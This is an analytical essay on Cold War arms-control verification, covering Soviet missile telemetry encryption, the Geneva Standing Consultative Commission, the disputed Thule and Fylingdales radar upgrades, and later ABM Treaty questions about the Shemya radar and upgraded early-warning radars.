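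From 1981 the Soviet Union reportedly encrypted a large part of the telemetry from its new missiles, with press estimates ranging from 30 to 98%. The United States hesitated for months before raising this in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in 1983, reportedly because the Reagan administration didn't want to lend legitimacy to a treaty that the United States had never ratified. The Soviet side maintained that its encryption impeded nothing and offered to discuss the matter if the Americans would specify which channels they needed. The Americans refused, saying the Soviet Union already knew which ones they were.

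The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaties, urged Washington to name the channels, arguing that this would reveal little more if the Soviet Union was already blocking them. But a list of the channels that analysts needed would also have revealed which ones they could do without, and therefore something about what their radars and ships could measure. Graybeal had warned of this "slippery slope" in 1979. He believed that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating, and that protecting it mattered more than reassuring the public.

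The Federation thought that the United States was "probably justified" in alleging a violation, but that the alleged violation mattered little because other sensors covered the same tests. This argument is right for counting missiles but less convincing for the SS-25, because the 5% rule in that dispute depended partly on throw-weight.

Neither side gave way while SALT II lasted. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, and in May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by it. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) settled the dispute by dropping the test of whether encryption "impedes" verification. With a few exceptions, it banned encrypting data from flight tests of long-range missiles, storing the data in capsules, or withholding it in other ways. It also required each side to give the other recordings of its telemetry and the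 information needed to read them.

### The commission in Geneva

Complaints about these matters went to the SCC, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commissioners took turns presiding, told each other in advance what they meant to raise, and could exchange messages between sessions. They had no power to rule on a complaint. The proceedings were private, and neither commissioner could publish them without the other's consent, although the American side held that this rule did not bind the US government.

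Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the SCC spent only a small fraction of its time on compliance. Most of its work was on procedures, such as what a state must do to a missile launcher before it no longer counts. Besides the complaints about silos and concealment, it handled several others before 1981:

| Raised by | Question | Outcome |
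|---|---|---|
| United States | SA-5 radar tracking missiles during tests, 1973–74 | Soviet side denied testing it in an ABM mode; the activity soon stopped |
| United States | New ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, 1975 | Soviet side said Kamchatka was already a test range, and confirmed that it had only one other |
| United States | 41 old missile launchers not dismantled on time, 1976 | Soviet side admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, and agreed to hold back new submarines until it caught up |
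| Soviet Union | 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles | United States described their condition; SALT II exempted them |
| Soviet Union | Incomplete dismantling of an unfinished ABM site in Montana | United States showed photographs from before and after; the complaint apparently lapsed |

Buchheim said the Soviet side insisted on a roughly equal number of complaints from each government. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised the Atlas and Titan launchers partly to keep the numbers even. The United States had sold many of these silos to private owners, and a Soviet official could have looked up the sales in county records or walked up to the door.

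The defenders had a fair amount of evidence. Buchheim said that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or later intelligence had removed the concern. He and Graybeal both said that privacy helped, because a government will answer an accusation of cheating in private that it would have to reject in public. However, they were judging a body they had run. Graybeal acknowledged one clear Soviet breach, the late dismantling, but he considered it a breach of the SCC's procedures because he didn't believe the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than allowed.

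Melvin Laird, a former US defence secretary, had written in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union violated its treaties repeatedly and flagrantly. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. The senators worried more about incentives. John Glenn feared that an administration that had spent months selling a treaty to the public would be slow to report that the other side was breaking it. Edmund Muskie pointed out that people are more inclined to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that everything has been resolved. For example, after the late dismantling, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson cited CIA documents to claim that the Soviet Union had finished the work in October 1976, months after saying it was done. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union had met the June deadline. The government censored parts of the published testimony about the episode, so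 an outsider could not tell who was right.

Another weakness, which the defenders' summary obscures, is that the SCC could end a practice but had no way to undo its results. When the Soviet Union stopped using the SA-5 radar in missile tests, for example, it kept whatever it had learned from the earlier tests.

After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the American government used the SCC less for settling disputes. Everard, in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, argues that Washington "heavily downplayed" it between 1981 and 1985 and failed to use it for specific complaints, while accusations in the press made useful talks harder. He traces this to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against SALT II and supplied many of Reagan's appointees. Paul Nitze, later co-author of the memorandum on Krasnoyarsk, was one of its founders. In January 1984 the administration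 sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of seven violations of arms-control agreements.

The SCC kept holding about two sessions a year, as its rules required. The 16th opened in August 1979, and the *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) sets out choices for the American delegation before a session, presumably the 29th, that opened on 9 October 1985. But the two governments had become less willing to settle anything there. SALT II's vague wording on concealment depended on that willingness, because the treaty's negotiators had counted on the SCC to work out its meaning case by case. To that extent the critics were right that the SCC was a weak safeguard, even if much of the blame for its later record belongs to the two governments.

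### What later treaties added

The weapons had also become harder to count from outside. A missile on a truck, unlike one in a silo, can be in a forest one day and a garage the next. Satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone or the spare missiles in a warehouse. SALT II banned the Soviet SS-16, which was essentially the shorter-range SS-20 with a third stage. The Soviet Union kept some SS-16s in storage at its Plesetsk test centre, and the Federation of American Scientists gave estimates ranging from 40 to 200.

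Even for large, fixed objects, a party's own report could be more accurate than the other side's estimate. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report that it was six submarine launchers over the level at which it had to start retiring older ones. The Soviet Union reported 23, and American analysts then confirmed the higher figure.

SALT II began to build on such reports by giving the SCC an agreed set of figures on each side's missiles and bombers, which the parties were to update at every session. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles including the SS-20, added inspectors. They checked the declared figures at the bases, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent post at the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory still made the SS-25, whose first stage looked much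 like that of the banned SS-20.

START applied these methods to long-range missiles. Each side told the other the location and technical details of its missiles, and displayed examples for inspectors to measure. Inspectors could also visit a base at short notice and count the warheads on a missile they chose. On request, a party had to bring mobile launchers into the open within hours so that the other side's satellites could count them. The new measures supplemented NTM, and some were meant to make satellite observation easier.

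The SCC continued to deal with the ABM Treaty, but START set up its own commission, which worked to deadlines. Under the commission's protocol, a party with an urgent concern could request a special session and propose a visit to the suspect site. The other side had to answer within seven days and could move the session by at most ten days. It could refuse the visit, but it could no longer leave the question unanswered for years.

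Measures of this kind last only as long as both governments cooperate. The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START, a later treaty, during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which left each side relying mainly on its own NTM again.

The ABM Treaty never included inspections. When the United States replaced the radars at Thule and Fylingdales in the 1980s, the Soviet Union could watch the new buildings go up, but it had no right to go inside.

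## Is a rebuilt radar an old one or a new one? Thule and Fylingdales

In 1972 the American warning stations at Thule and Fylingdales used a mixture of fixed reflectors and rotating dishes, and the ABM Treaty allowed them to remain. By the 1980s the radars were obsolete and hard to maintain, so the United States replaced them with phased arrays. It described this as modernising two old radars, but the Soviet Union objected that they were new radars in places where the treaty forbade them. The two countries argued about this from 1983 until at least the end of the decade.

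### From dishes to phased arrays

The US Air Force gave Raytheon, an American electronics company, the contract for Thule in July 1983. Raytheon built the new radar on an existing platform at the site that had no radar on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos*, the new radar was ten storeys high, cost about $100 million and went into operation on 24 June 1987. Workers were then taking down the four old reflectors, each about 120 metres wide, which had been in service since 1960. The new radar had two faces and needed 13 people per shift, half as many as before.

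Raytheon received the contract for Fylingdales later, in the autumn of 1988, and began building in the middle of 1989. The new radar had its own building near the old ones and three faces, which let it cover every direction. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament, the government expected it to be working by autumn 1992.

The Soviet Union first complained in private, soon after the United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar at the SCC's autumn session in 1983. Raytheon had signed the Thule contract only a few months earlier, so the timing is consistent with both a real grievance and a search for something to bargain with. In 1985 the Soviet government made the complaint public and offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at its two sites, but Washington refused. The Soviet Foreign Ministry protested again a month after the Thule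 radar started up. It argued that the treaty did not allow such a qualitatively new system outside American territory, and that the radar could become part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to develop a nationwide missile defence.

### The American case

The United States began its argument with the words "in the future" in Article VI(b), since Thule and Fylingdales had radars long before 1972. No article prohibited modernising those radars, so the United States considered itself free to modernise them.

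The United States called the work at Thule "modernisation by replacement", which means replacing a permitted installation with a new one and claiming the old one's legal status. The two sides had reportedly already agreed in the SCC that a state could upgrade an ABM site by replacing an old radar with a new one. That weakened any Soviet objection in principle to a new building for a radar that only gave warning.

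If the treaty had let the United States repair its equipment from 1960 but never replace it, the northern half of the American warning network would also have slowly disappeared as that equipment wore out. Nobody in 1972 had suggested that either side would be safer with less warning.

Finally, the Americans said that the radar's job had not changed. The commander at Thule told the Los Angeles Times that the new radar performed "exactly the same mission" as the old one, more efficiently. It was also poorly suited to anything else. The Congressional Research Service gives the width of its beam as about 70 km at a distance of 2,000 km. Even if the operators could locate a warhead to within a tenth of that width, an error of 7 km would be too large for steering an interceptor. And the stations were so far from the United States that they could watch only the early part of a warhead's flight.

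### The Soviet case

The Soviet Union made two separate complaints. The first was that these were new radars, because the buildings, antennas and electronics were all new. It argued that the United States was therefore deploying early-warning radars after 1972 in Greenland and Yorkshire, neither of which is on the periphery of American territory. This complaint would have applied equally to a new dish.

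The other objection concerned phased arrays in particular and is harder to answer. The American argument relied on the principle that a treaty allows whatever it doesn't prohibit. Agreed Statement F reverses that principle for large phased arrays by banning all but the exempt ones. Article VI, the basis of the exemption for early-warning radars, doesn't mention old radars. That omission was enough to keep a dish legal, but a phased array needed actual permission, and the treaty contained none for a site in another country.

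The American argument must be that Article VI allowed the existing stations by leaving them out of its ban, and that this exemption also covers whatever replaced them. This reading is possible, but it depends heavily on the words "in the future".

The new radars at Thule and Fylingdales did some tracking of objects in space, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their main purpose was early warning. The United States also could not easily have claimed the exemption for space-tracking radars, because it was rejecting the same Soviet claim about Krasnoyarsk.

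The Soviet reading also suited Moscow. The Soviet Union was replacing its ageing warning radars with phased arrays in the same years, and eight of the nine new radars stood on the edge of Soviet territory, as the treaty required. A strict rule on location therefore ruled out only the ninth, at Krasnoyarsk. The United States had put two of its most useful stations on its allies' land, where they could detect Soviet missiles early.

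### Whether the radars could do more than before

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States held that the work was meant to improve reliability and did not alter the radars' capabilities. The second claim is hard to accept, because the Los Angeles Times reported that the new Thule radar had a range of 3,200 miles, 200 more than the old one, and covered an arc of 240 degrees, 40 more than before.

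Those are increases of about 7% in range and 20% in arc. Either would have made Thule a new type of radar under a 5% rule like the one SALT II applied to missiles.

The change looks larger when measured by power-aperture product. Range grows with the fourth root of this product, so extending the range from 3,000 to 3,200 miles requires about 29% more (1.067⁴ ≈ 1.29). Searching a 20% wider arc in the same time raises the requirement by another 20%, for a total increase of about 55%. This estimate is rough because it assumes equally good receivers and the published ranges are round numbers.

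The main improvement, which neither figure reflects, was that a phased array can follow many objects at once. This helps a government under attack learn how many warheads are coming and where they will land. In *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*, Fischer (1993) examined the reasons the US Air Force had given Congress and concluded that the purpose was to get better data for warning and for assessing an attack. He also concluded that a strategy of fighting a nuclear war, rather than only deterring one, depended on such data. He still thought the radar would be of little use in a missile defence and that the work did not violate the spirit of the treaty.

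The claim of unchanged capability was wrong, but most of the extra capability was of a kind the treaty's drafters had been willing to allow. The American case is strongest as an argument about purpose, but the drafters had written rules about location and technology.

### What American officials had thought earlier

When a treaty's wording is unclear, its interpretation under international law also depends on how the parties behaved after signing it. That record did not help the Reagan administration. In April 1980, under President Carter, the Air Force told Congress of a decision not to build phased arrays at Thule and Fylingdales, partly because they might conflict with the ABM Treaty.

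The Reagan administration said that the Carter administration had judged the plan legal. It seems to have been referring to a low-level study that no senior official had endorsed. William Perry had been responsible, as an undersecretary of defence under Carter, for ensuring that American programmes complied with treaties, and he indicated that he had never approved phased arrays at those sites.

Perry also joined a 1986 critique by the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of American foreign-policy experts, which found that the treaty "does not provide a strong legal base" for the new radars. The critique was hardly partisan, since one of the group's chairmen was Brent Scowcroft, a Republican who later became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser. The group accepted that a state may modernise an installation, but denied that this lets the state move it into a category with different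 and tighter limits. It compared the case to replacing a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one, which the treaty banned.

Members of the American delegation that negotiated the treaty disagreed about the two radars. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator; John Rhinelander, the legal adviser; and Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary, considered both radars probable violations. Sidney Graybeal, who later became SCC commissioner, strongly defended them. The negotiating record was still secret in 1990, so outsiders could not check their recollections against it.

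In 1987 Rhinelander scored the two sites on a scale from 0, for full compliance, to 100, for the clearest possible violation. He gave Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70, which suggests he thought the case was arguable. Fylingdales may have scored higher because it needed a new building, while Thule's new radar stood on an old platform. Fylingdales' third face probably also raised its score, because it let the radar look in every direction rather than only outward.

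The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, an opinion article from November 1986, made fun of the argument from the platform. It compared this to the old joke about grandfather's axe, which has had two new handles and a new head but is still his axe. The article's reply was that the United States had turned the axe into a chainsaw, and chainsaws were illegal. (It also claimed that the new Fylingdales radar would be miles from the old one, which turned out to be wrong.)

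The same article counted eight large phased arrays on each side, including those then planned. It proposed that the two governments accept all of them, including Krasnoyarsk, and build no more except by mutual agreement. They would then freeze the existing radars: neither side would add faces, turn the old ones or change the physical characteristics of the signal, such as its frequency. This would have been a proper limit on upgrades to early-warning radars, which the treaty lacked, and the other side could have checked most of it with satellites and receivers. It would also have meant excusing Krasnoyarsk, which Washington regarded as a plain violation, and no such freeze followed.

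The Soviet Union had the better argument on the wording alone, mainly because of Agreed Statement F. If there was a breach, it did little damage to the treaty's purpose.

### Denmark and Britain

The radars stood on the territory of two allies that had not signed the ABM Treaty. Greenland belongs to Denmark, which kept control of foreign and defence policy when it granted the island home rule in 1979. According to Fischer, the new radar became a major issue in Denmark in early 1987, with many contradictory claims in the press and parliament about what it could do. A broad majority in parliament passed a resolution stressing that the radar should not become part of SDI or any other ABM system.

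The resolution covered the radar's use but not its hardware, so nothing visible at Thule would have shown whether the United States was keeping to it. People in Greenland knew even less. Ussarqak Qujaukitsoq, who represented the area in the island's legislature, told the Los Angeles Times, "We don't have the information." Greenland's governing parties set up a committee on foreign and security policy, which looked like a challenge to Denmark's control of those areas.

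The British government was more confident in public than in private. *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States*, a study based on declassified papers, reproduces a March 1985 minute from the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. Heseltine had resisted an American request for a joint NATO statement deploring Soviet treaty violations. His experts did not think the evidence could yet show whether Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty. He also reminded Thatcher of the plans for Fylingdales, "where we could face charges from the Russians" of an American breach, though he did not write that the plans would be one. He complained that the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his team had been dismissive.

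Less than a year later, Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the treaty did not prohibit modernising existing early-warning radars (Hansard, 1986). In July 1987, the Foreign Office minister David Mellor told the Commons the same and added that the government was satisfied that the work fully conformed with American obligations (Hansard, 1987). Neither minister mentioned Agreed Statement F when defending the change to a phased array. In November 1989, the defence minister Archie Hamilton said that Britain was not a party to the treaty and had "no locus to interpret it", but then said that the modernisation fully conformed with it (Hansard, 1989).

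Britain and Denmark had more power over the upgrade than the SCC did, because they could have refused to host the new radars. But both depended on the United States for their defence, and Britain was buying American Trident missiles at the time. Neither was likely to refuse over a disputed reading of a treaty to which it was not a party.

### How the dispute ended

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the Krasnoyarsk radar had violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, he argued that dismantling it would give his government the legal and moral right to demand a clear answer about Greenland and England. He still described the American stations there as "being modernized in violation of the treaty".

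Over the following months he softened his demand from removing the radars to inspecting them. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit both stations as a confidence-building gesture, but it continued to reject the charge.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2000 that the two nations "addressed and resolved this issue" in the SCC, but gave neither a date nor terms. If that is right, the settlement must have come after Shevardnadze's speech, and it may have consisted mostly of the visits. The United States kept both radars. The two sides probably did not agree on a general rule for rebuilt radars, because the Congressional Research Service expected Russia to ask again at the next upgrade whether the changes had turned the stations into "future" radars. Most likely, the Soviet Union let the matter drop. It had bigger concerns by 1990, and it had given up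 its best bargaining chip when it promised to dismantle Krasnoyarsk without getting anything in return at Thule.

Visits could not have settled the legal question in any case, because the two sides disagreed about what the treaty said. Inspectors are useful when one side doubts what the other has built, but here both sides knew that the United States had built large phased arrays for early warning.

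Delay also helped the builder. The Soviet Union had complained about Thule almost from the day of the contract, but the SCC had no power to stop the work during discussions. Four years later, the new radar was running and the United States was dismantling the old one. A compromise in 1987 would have meant giving up a working radar, rather than the set of drawings that was at stake in 1983.

### When building work becomes a breach

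A complaint is most likely to succeed early in construction, so it matters when a forbidden installation first counts as a violation. In the 1980s, the United States called the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, although it was never finished. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Controversies Abound in Wake of Clinton Visit to Europe* (2000), the Reagan administration told the Soviet Union that any work on a system the treaty did not permit was already a breach.

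In 2000 this position became awkward. The Clinton administration was considering a new radar on Shemya, the Aleutian island that had come up in the SCC in 1975, as the first piece of its limited national missile defence. This one would track warheads precisely enough to direct interceptors at them, which made it an ABM radar, and it would stand outside the only area where the treaty allowed the United States to have ABM radars.

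The question was urgent because of the weather. Boese (2000), in *Pentagon Defends NMD Plans Amid Growing Skepticism*, explains that the building season on Shemya is very short. To have the defence working by 2005, the Pentagon wanted to award contracts in the autumn of 2000, ship materials the following spring and start building that summer. If pouring the first concrete in May 2001 was going to be a breach, President Clinton would have had to give the six months' notice of withdrawal around the end of 2000, in his last weeks in office.

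The White House asked for legal advice. According to AFP's *Clinton Gets ABM Treaty And Deployment Options Spelled Out* (2000), lawyers for the National Security Council, the State Department, the secretary of defence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff went through the construction schedule to find the point at which the work would violate the treaty. They found several, which a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs described as "points along a continuum", each with a legal analysis behind it. On 15 June, according to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, confirmed that the lawyers had produced options but declined to describe them before the president had seen them.

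The three points and their dates come from CBS News' *Split Over Missile Shield Plan*, which relayed the New York Times. The table adds the stricter position from the 1980s.

| The breach occurs with | Planned date | Who held this view |
|---|---|---|
| Any work on the site | By May 2001 | The Reagan administration, about Soviet radars |
| The first concrete | May 2001 | An option in the lawyers' advice |
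| A finished foundation | Late 2001 or 2002 | An option in the lawyers' advice |
| Rails to carry the radar | 2002 | An option in the lawyers' advice, and the view of Defence Secretary William Cohen |

Senior State Department officials disagreed with Cohen about the rails, and he defended his view before a Senate committee on 25 July. AIP's *Defense Secretary Cohen on Upcoming Missile Defense Decision* (2000) reports him saying that pouring concrete might not be a breach but installing the rails would be. He added that the Russians would probably say the breach occurred "the minute you cut down a tree".

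The case for a late point is that a foundation can't detect anything, and its owner can still abandon it or build something else on it. The treaty bans deploying a radar in the wrong place, and a foundation is not a deployed radar. A late point is also easier to enforce, because observers usually can't tell from a satellite photograph what a foundation is for. American analysts recognised Krasnoyarsk by the shape of the building and the direction it faced, which they couldn't have seen before the walls went up.

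But the drafters had limited large radars because they take so long to build, and a late definition of when construction begins uses up some of that time. At Shemya, about four years would have passed between the first concrete and a working defence. Under Cohen's reading, the United States could have built lawfully for roughly the first year and given notice only when the rails were about to go in, which would have shortened Russia's formal warning by about as much. The treaty also banned providing "a base" for a national defence, which is hard to read as permitting a concrete foundation for one. The purpose of the foundation on Shemya was also clear, since the Pentagon had published the plan.

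The advice also seemed written to reach the conclusion the administration wanted. An official told the New York Times that the administration was trying to "free up as much wiggle room as it can". According to Disarmament Diplomacy, when the newspaper asked how the government had reached a more convenient reading than before, a Pentagon official answered, "Better lawyers." It is hard for a state to adopt a softer rule for its own construction after accusing another state of cheating because of an unfinished building.

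It is less clear how firmly the earlier rule bound the United States. AFP described it as a legal understanding that formed part of the treaty, but Boese wrote that there was no agreed understanding of when building such a system becomes a clear violation. The two accounts are consistent if the Reagan administration stated its position to Moscow but the two sides never wrote it into a joint text. In that case, Clinton could change the position, though Russia could ignore the change.

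Clinton never had to choose between the lawyers' readings. After a test interceptor missed its target in July, he announced on 1 September that he would not authorise deployment for the time being. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton NMD Decision Welcomed Abroad, Reactions at Home Are Mixed* quotes him as saying that this would give Washington time to answer its allies' questions. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty before the rails were due to be laid, so the readings were never tested.

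The plan for 2005 also included Thule and Fylingdales. The work there would have changed the electronics and software but not the outside of the buildings, so there would have been no concrete or rails to argue about.

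## Upgrades that do not show from outside: new computers in old radars

The missile defence that President Clinton considered in 2000 had to pick up warheads early in their flight, and the United States already had five radars that could do so. Two were at Thule and Fylingdales. The other three were PAVE PAWS radars at Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California and Clear in Alaska, where workers were installing equipment from a disused site in Texas. The Pentagon planned to adapt all five by late 2005 under its Upgraded Early Warning Radar programme. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon expected this to cost about $1.2 billion, or 4% of its estimate for the whole defence.

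### What would change inside the buildings

In the planned defence, a satellite would detect a missile launch and the command centre would direct an early-warning radar where to look. The upgraded radar would track the missile and determine whether it was a threat. If it was, the command centre would launch an interceptor and alert the more precise radar on Shemya, which would guide the interceptor until its own sensor took over. Starting early would leave time to fire one interceptor, see whether it had hit, and fire another.

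Raytheon would do most of the work. It would replace the computers, displays and communications equipment with commercial products and build a new exciter-receiver, the unit that generates the radar's signal and decodes the echo. It would also rewrite the software, in seven stages, to pick out small objects near the horizon. The new communications equipment would send the objects' position and velocity directly to the missile defence's command system.

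The frequency, power, antennas, exterior and number of operators would stay the same. The Clinton administration said that the programme would save money by reusing about 80% of the equipment at the sites.

### How much better the radars would measure

The main gain was in range resolution, which is how far apart two objects must be, along the line of sight, for the radar to see two echoes instead of one. If one object is a distance d behind another, the signal has to travel an extra 2d, so its echo arrives later by 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. The shortest delay that a radar can distinguish is roughly 1 divided by its bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in each pulse. Setting the two equal gives:

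resolution = c / (2 × bandwidth)

Light travels at about 300 million metres per second, so a bandwidth of 1 MHz (a million cycles per second) gives a resolution of 150 m. The Congressional Research Service took its radar figures from *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study of the planned defence by a group that the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology organised.

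| Radar | Bandwidth when tracking | Range resolution |
|---|---|---|
| PAVE PAWS | 1 MHz | 150 m |
| Thule and Fylingdales | 5–10 MHz | 15–30 m |
| All five after the upgrade | up to 30 MHz | 5 m at best |

All five radars operated in the 30 MHz band between 420 and 450 MHz. Before the upgrade, each pulse used only part of that band. The new exciter-receiver could use all of it, but no software could make the resolution much finer than 5 m without a wider band.

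Finer resolution matters because a warhead travels near other objects, including the missile's empty last stage, fragments and perhaps decoys. If these objects lie within 150 m of each other in range, a PAVE PAWS radar registers them as one echo. With a resolution of 5 m, it can count most of them and track each one. It can also roughly estimate an object's length, since the echo from a long rocket stage is more spread out than that from a warhead a couple of metres long.

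The upgrade would not narrow the radars' beams, so it would not improve their measurement of direction. An upgraded radar would measure a warhead's distance far more accurately than its sideways position. It also couldn't use length to distinguish a warhead from a decoy of the same size and shape. The administration accepted that the radars could accurately track only a few warheads accompanied by simple decoys.

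None of this would have changed the power-aperture product at any of the five sites, because the formula does not include bandwidth. Yet the resolution of PAVE PAWS would have become 30 times finer, and that of Thule and Fylingdales three to six times finer.

A radar can even detect warheads farther away without any change in the product, because the product does not include the receiver's sensitivity. If new electronics and software let a radar detect an echo half as strong as before, its range increases by about 19% (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), the same gain as from doubling the power. The Congressional Research Service listed the radars' detection range as unchanged at 5,000 km or more, but also said the upgrade was meant to detect warhead-sized objects farther away. These statements can both be true if the 5,000 km refers to larger targets.

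### Three questions under the treaty

The Congressional Research Service saw three possible conflicts with the ABM Treaty. The most serious was that the United States would give an ABM role to radars that were not ABM radars. Under its strict reading, Article VI(a) prohibited both feeding the radars' data to the defence and testing the radars with it, which was "precisely what the United States intends to do".

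Another question was whether the upgrade would turn Thule and Fylingdales into "future" early-warning radars, which the treaty allowed only on the edge of American territory. When the United States rebuilt the two stations in the 1980s, it claimed that their capabilities were unchanged. It could hardly claim this in 2000, when the purpose of the work was to change them. It could still argue that the radars were where they had been before 1972. The treaty did not specify whether a radar's identity depended on its hardware or on what it could do. The case for calling these the same radars was much stronger than in the 1980s if hardware was the test, since the buildings and antennas would stay, but weaker if capability was.

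The remaining conflict was with Article IX, which banned deploying ABM systems or their components abroad. The conflict arose only at Thule and Fylingdales, and only if the upgrade made them ABM radars. The ban also gave the host governments a reason to hesitate. The Danish government wanted any use of the Thule radar to comply with existing international agreements, and a British parliamentary committee warned Washington not to take Britain's full cooperation for granted. The United States could have left both stations out. Many analysts thought its three radars at home would suffice against missiles from East Asia, though not from the Middle East.

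In a footnote, the Congressional Research Service added that the upgrades alone might not violate the treaty if the United States kept using the radars only for early warning, and that the clear breach would come when it tested them together with other parts of the defence. The argument has some merit, because better resolution also improves warning, and the treaty did not restrict the quality of warning. But Article VI(a) banned both giving such a radar the capability to counter missiles and testing it in that role, and the Pentagon was openly adding that capability.

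If the footnote was right, the treaty offered much less protection than its drafters intended. The United States could have lawfully installed the new computers, receivers and software at all five sites and then waited. Russia's warning time would have shrunk from the years it takes to build a radar to the time needed to connect the radars to the command system and test them.

### The amendment of January 2000

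In Geneva in January 2000, the Clinton administration gave Russia a draft protocol that would have changed the treaty, rather than relying on the footnote. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, obtained a Russian version in Moscow and published an English translation in April. The US government neither confirmed nor denied that the document was authentic.

The text reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* would have let each country use early-warning radars "in existence on December 1, 1999" to perform ABM functions in support of a limited defence. Each could also have built one additional ABM radar anywhere on its territory, which would have made the Shemya radar legal. The draft made exceptions to Articles VI(a) and IX but not to the rule on "future" early-warning radars, presumably because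 the Americans considered an upgraded radar to be an existing one.

This was grandfathering again, with a new date. Any radar that existed on that date could take on the new role, however capable its owner later made it. The drafters also left it open to dispute whether unfinished radars counted. They distinguished between missile launchers in operation and those under construction, but described early-warning radars only as "in existence". Russia had a half-built radar near Irkutsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Russia Radar Aid if ABM Treaty Altered* (1999), the Clinton administration had offered to help complete it if Russia agreed to renegotiate the treaty.

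The draft's annex on verification would have given Russia very little information about the upgrades. Each side would have had to report the name and coordinates of each early-warning radar, which the other side presumably already knew from its satellites. Routine inspections would have covered launchers and stored interceptors. A side with a particular concern could have asked to visit another site, but the other side could have refused as long as it answered within seven days.

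The American talking points show why the annex concentrated on interceptors. In them, negotiators told Russia that the speed at which the United States could build interceptors, "not radars", was a key factor preventing rapid expansion. By Nitze and Timbie's account, the drafters of 1972 had reasoned almost the opposite way, limiting large radars because they took longest to build. The American negotiators had an interest in playing down the radars, but they were probably right. By 2000 the United States already had its large radars and could adapt them without new construction. Interceptors still needed silos, and according to the talking points, digging them would take several years and be easy to detect.

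Russia refused to discuss specific amendments. The Congressional Research Service thought Russia might eventually accept the interceptors in Alaska but not the new role for the radars. In that case, the United States would have had to break the treaty or settle for a less capable defence.

### What Russia could have checked

A receiver could have detected part of the upgrade, though a camera satellite would have been of little use. A radar has to transmit a wider band of frequencies to get finer resolution, and anyone recording its pulses can measure the bandwidth. A treaty could therefore have capped bandwidth at, say, 10 MHz, which Thule and Fylingdales already reached. The freeze on early-warning radars that the *Los Angeles Times* article proposed in 1986 might have covered bandwidth, since it included the physical characteristics of the signal. But an owner could get around such a cap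 by installing the new equipment and saving the wide pulses for a war, and new software that only processes the echoes better does not change the transmitted signal.

Joint tests are easier to notice, because an interceptor launch is conspicuous and a listener can record whether an early-warning radar is transmitting at the time. But these radars transmit day and night and routinely track missiles that cross their view, so a transmission during a launch is weak evidence of a joint test. The evidence would be stronger if the interceptor took off before any ABM radar could have detected the target, because some other sensor must then have supplied the data, though that sensor might have been a satellite.

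The data link was the most important change legally, because it would have made the radars part of the missile defence. It was also among the hardest to observe. The five radars already sent data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. A new link to the missile defence could use a buried cable or an encrypted channel. Inspectors inside the building might have traced the lines leaving it, but they couldn't have stopped NORAD from forwarding the data. Likewise, the United States could not easily rule out that Soviet early-warning radars were already alerting the interceptors around Moscow.

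The remaining option was for a treaty to require each side to declare what its early-warning radars were connected to, what upgrades it planned and when it would test them with interceptors. The other side could not have confirmed all of this, but a false declaration would itself have breached the treaty, and documents or defectors might have exposed it. Russia already had much of this information about the American radars, because the Pentagon had published fact sheets on the upgrade and the Congressional Research Service had given the planned month of delivery for each site. The United States could not count on Russia to be as open.

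A promise to leave equipment out is especially hard to check. In the late 1980s, the American organisation running SDI was planning a new early-warning satellite, the Boost Surveillance and Tracking System, to detect the heat of rising missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed such satellites unless they could substitute for an ABM radar. The organisation said the first satellite could not do this, mainly because its onboard computers and communications would not be good enough. The Soviet Union would have had virtually no way to verify that a satellite in orbit did not carry better computers and communications.

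Such a gap may not last long either. In 1988 the same organisation argued that an airborne infrared sensor was lawful, partly because it couldn't continuously track an uncooperative target. The next year the organisation announced an upgrade to add that ability.

### After the treaty

The incoming Bush administration had no interest in an amendment that would keep the treaty's other limits. Its position, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) described it, was that the United States had to withdraw to pursue missile defences. The treaty ended in June 2002, more than a year before the first upgraded radar was due, so the two countries never had to settle the three legal questions. Britain agreed to the Fylingdales upgrade in 2003, and Denmark agreed to the Thule upgrade in 2004.

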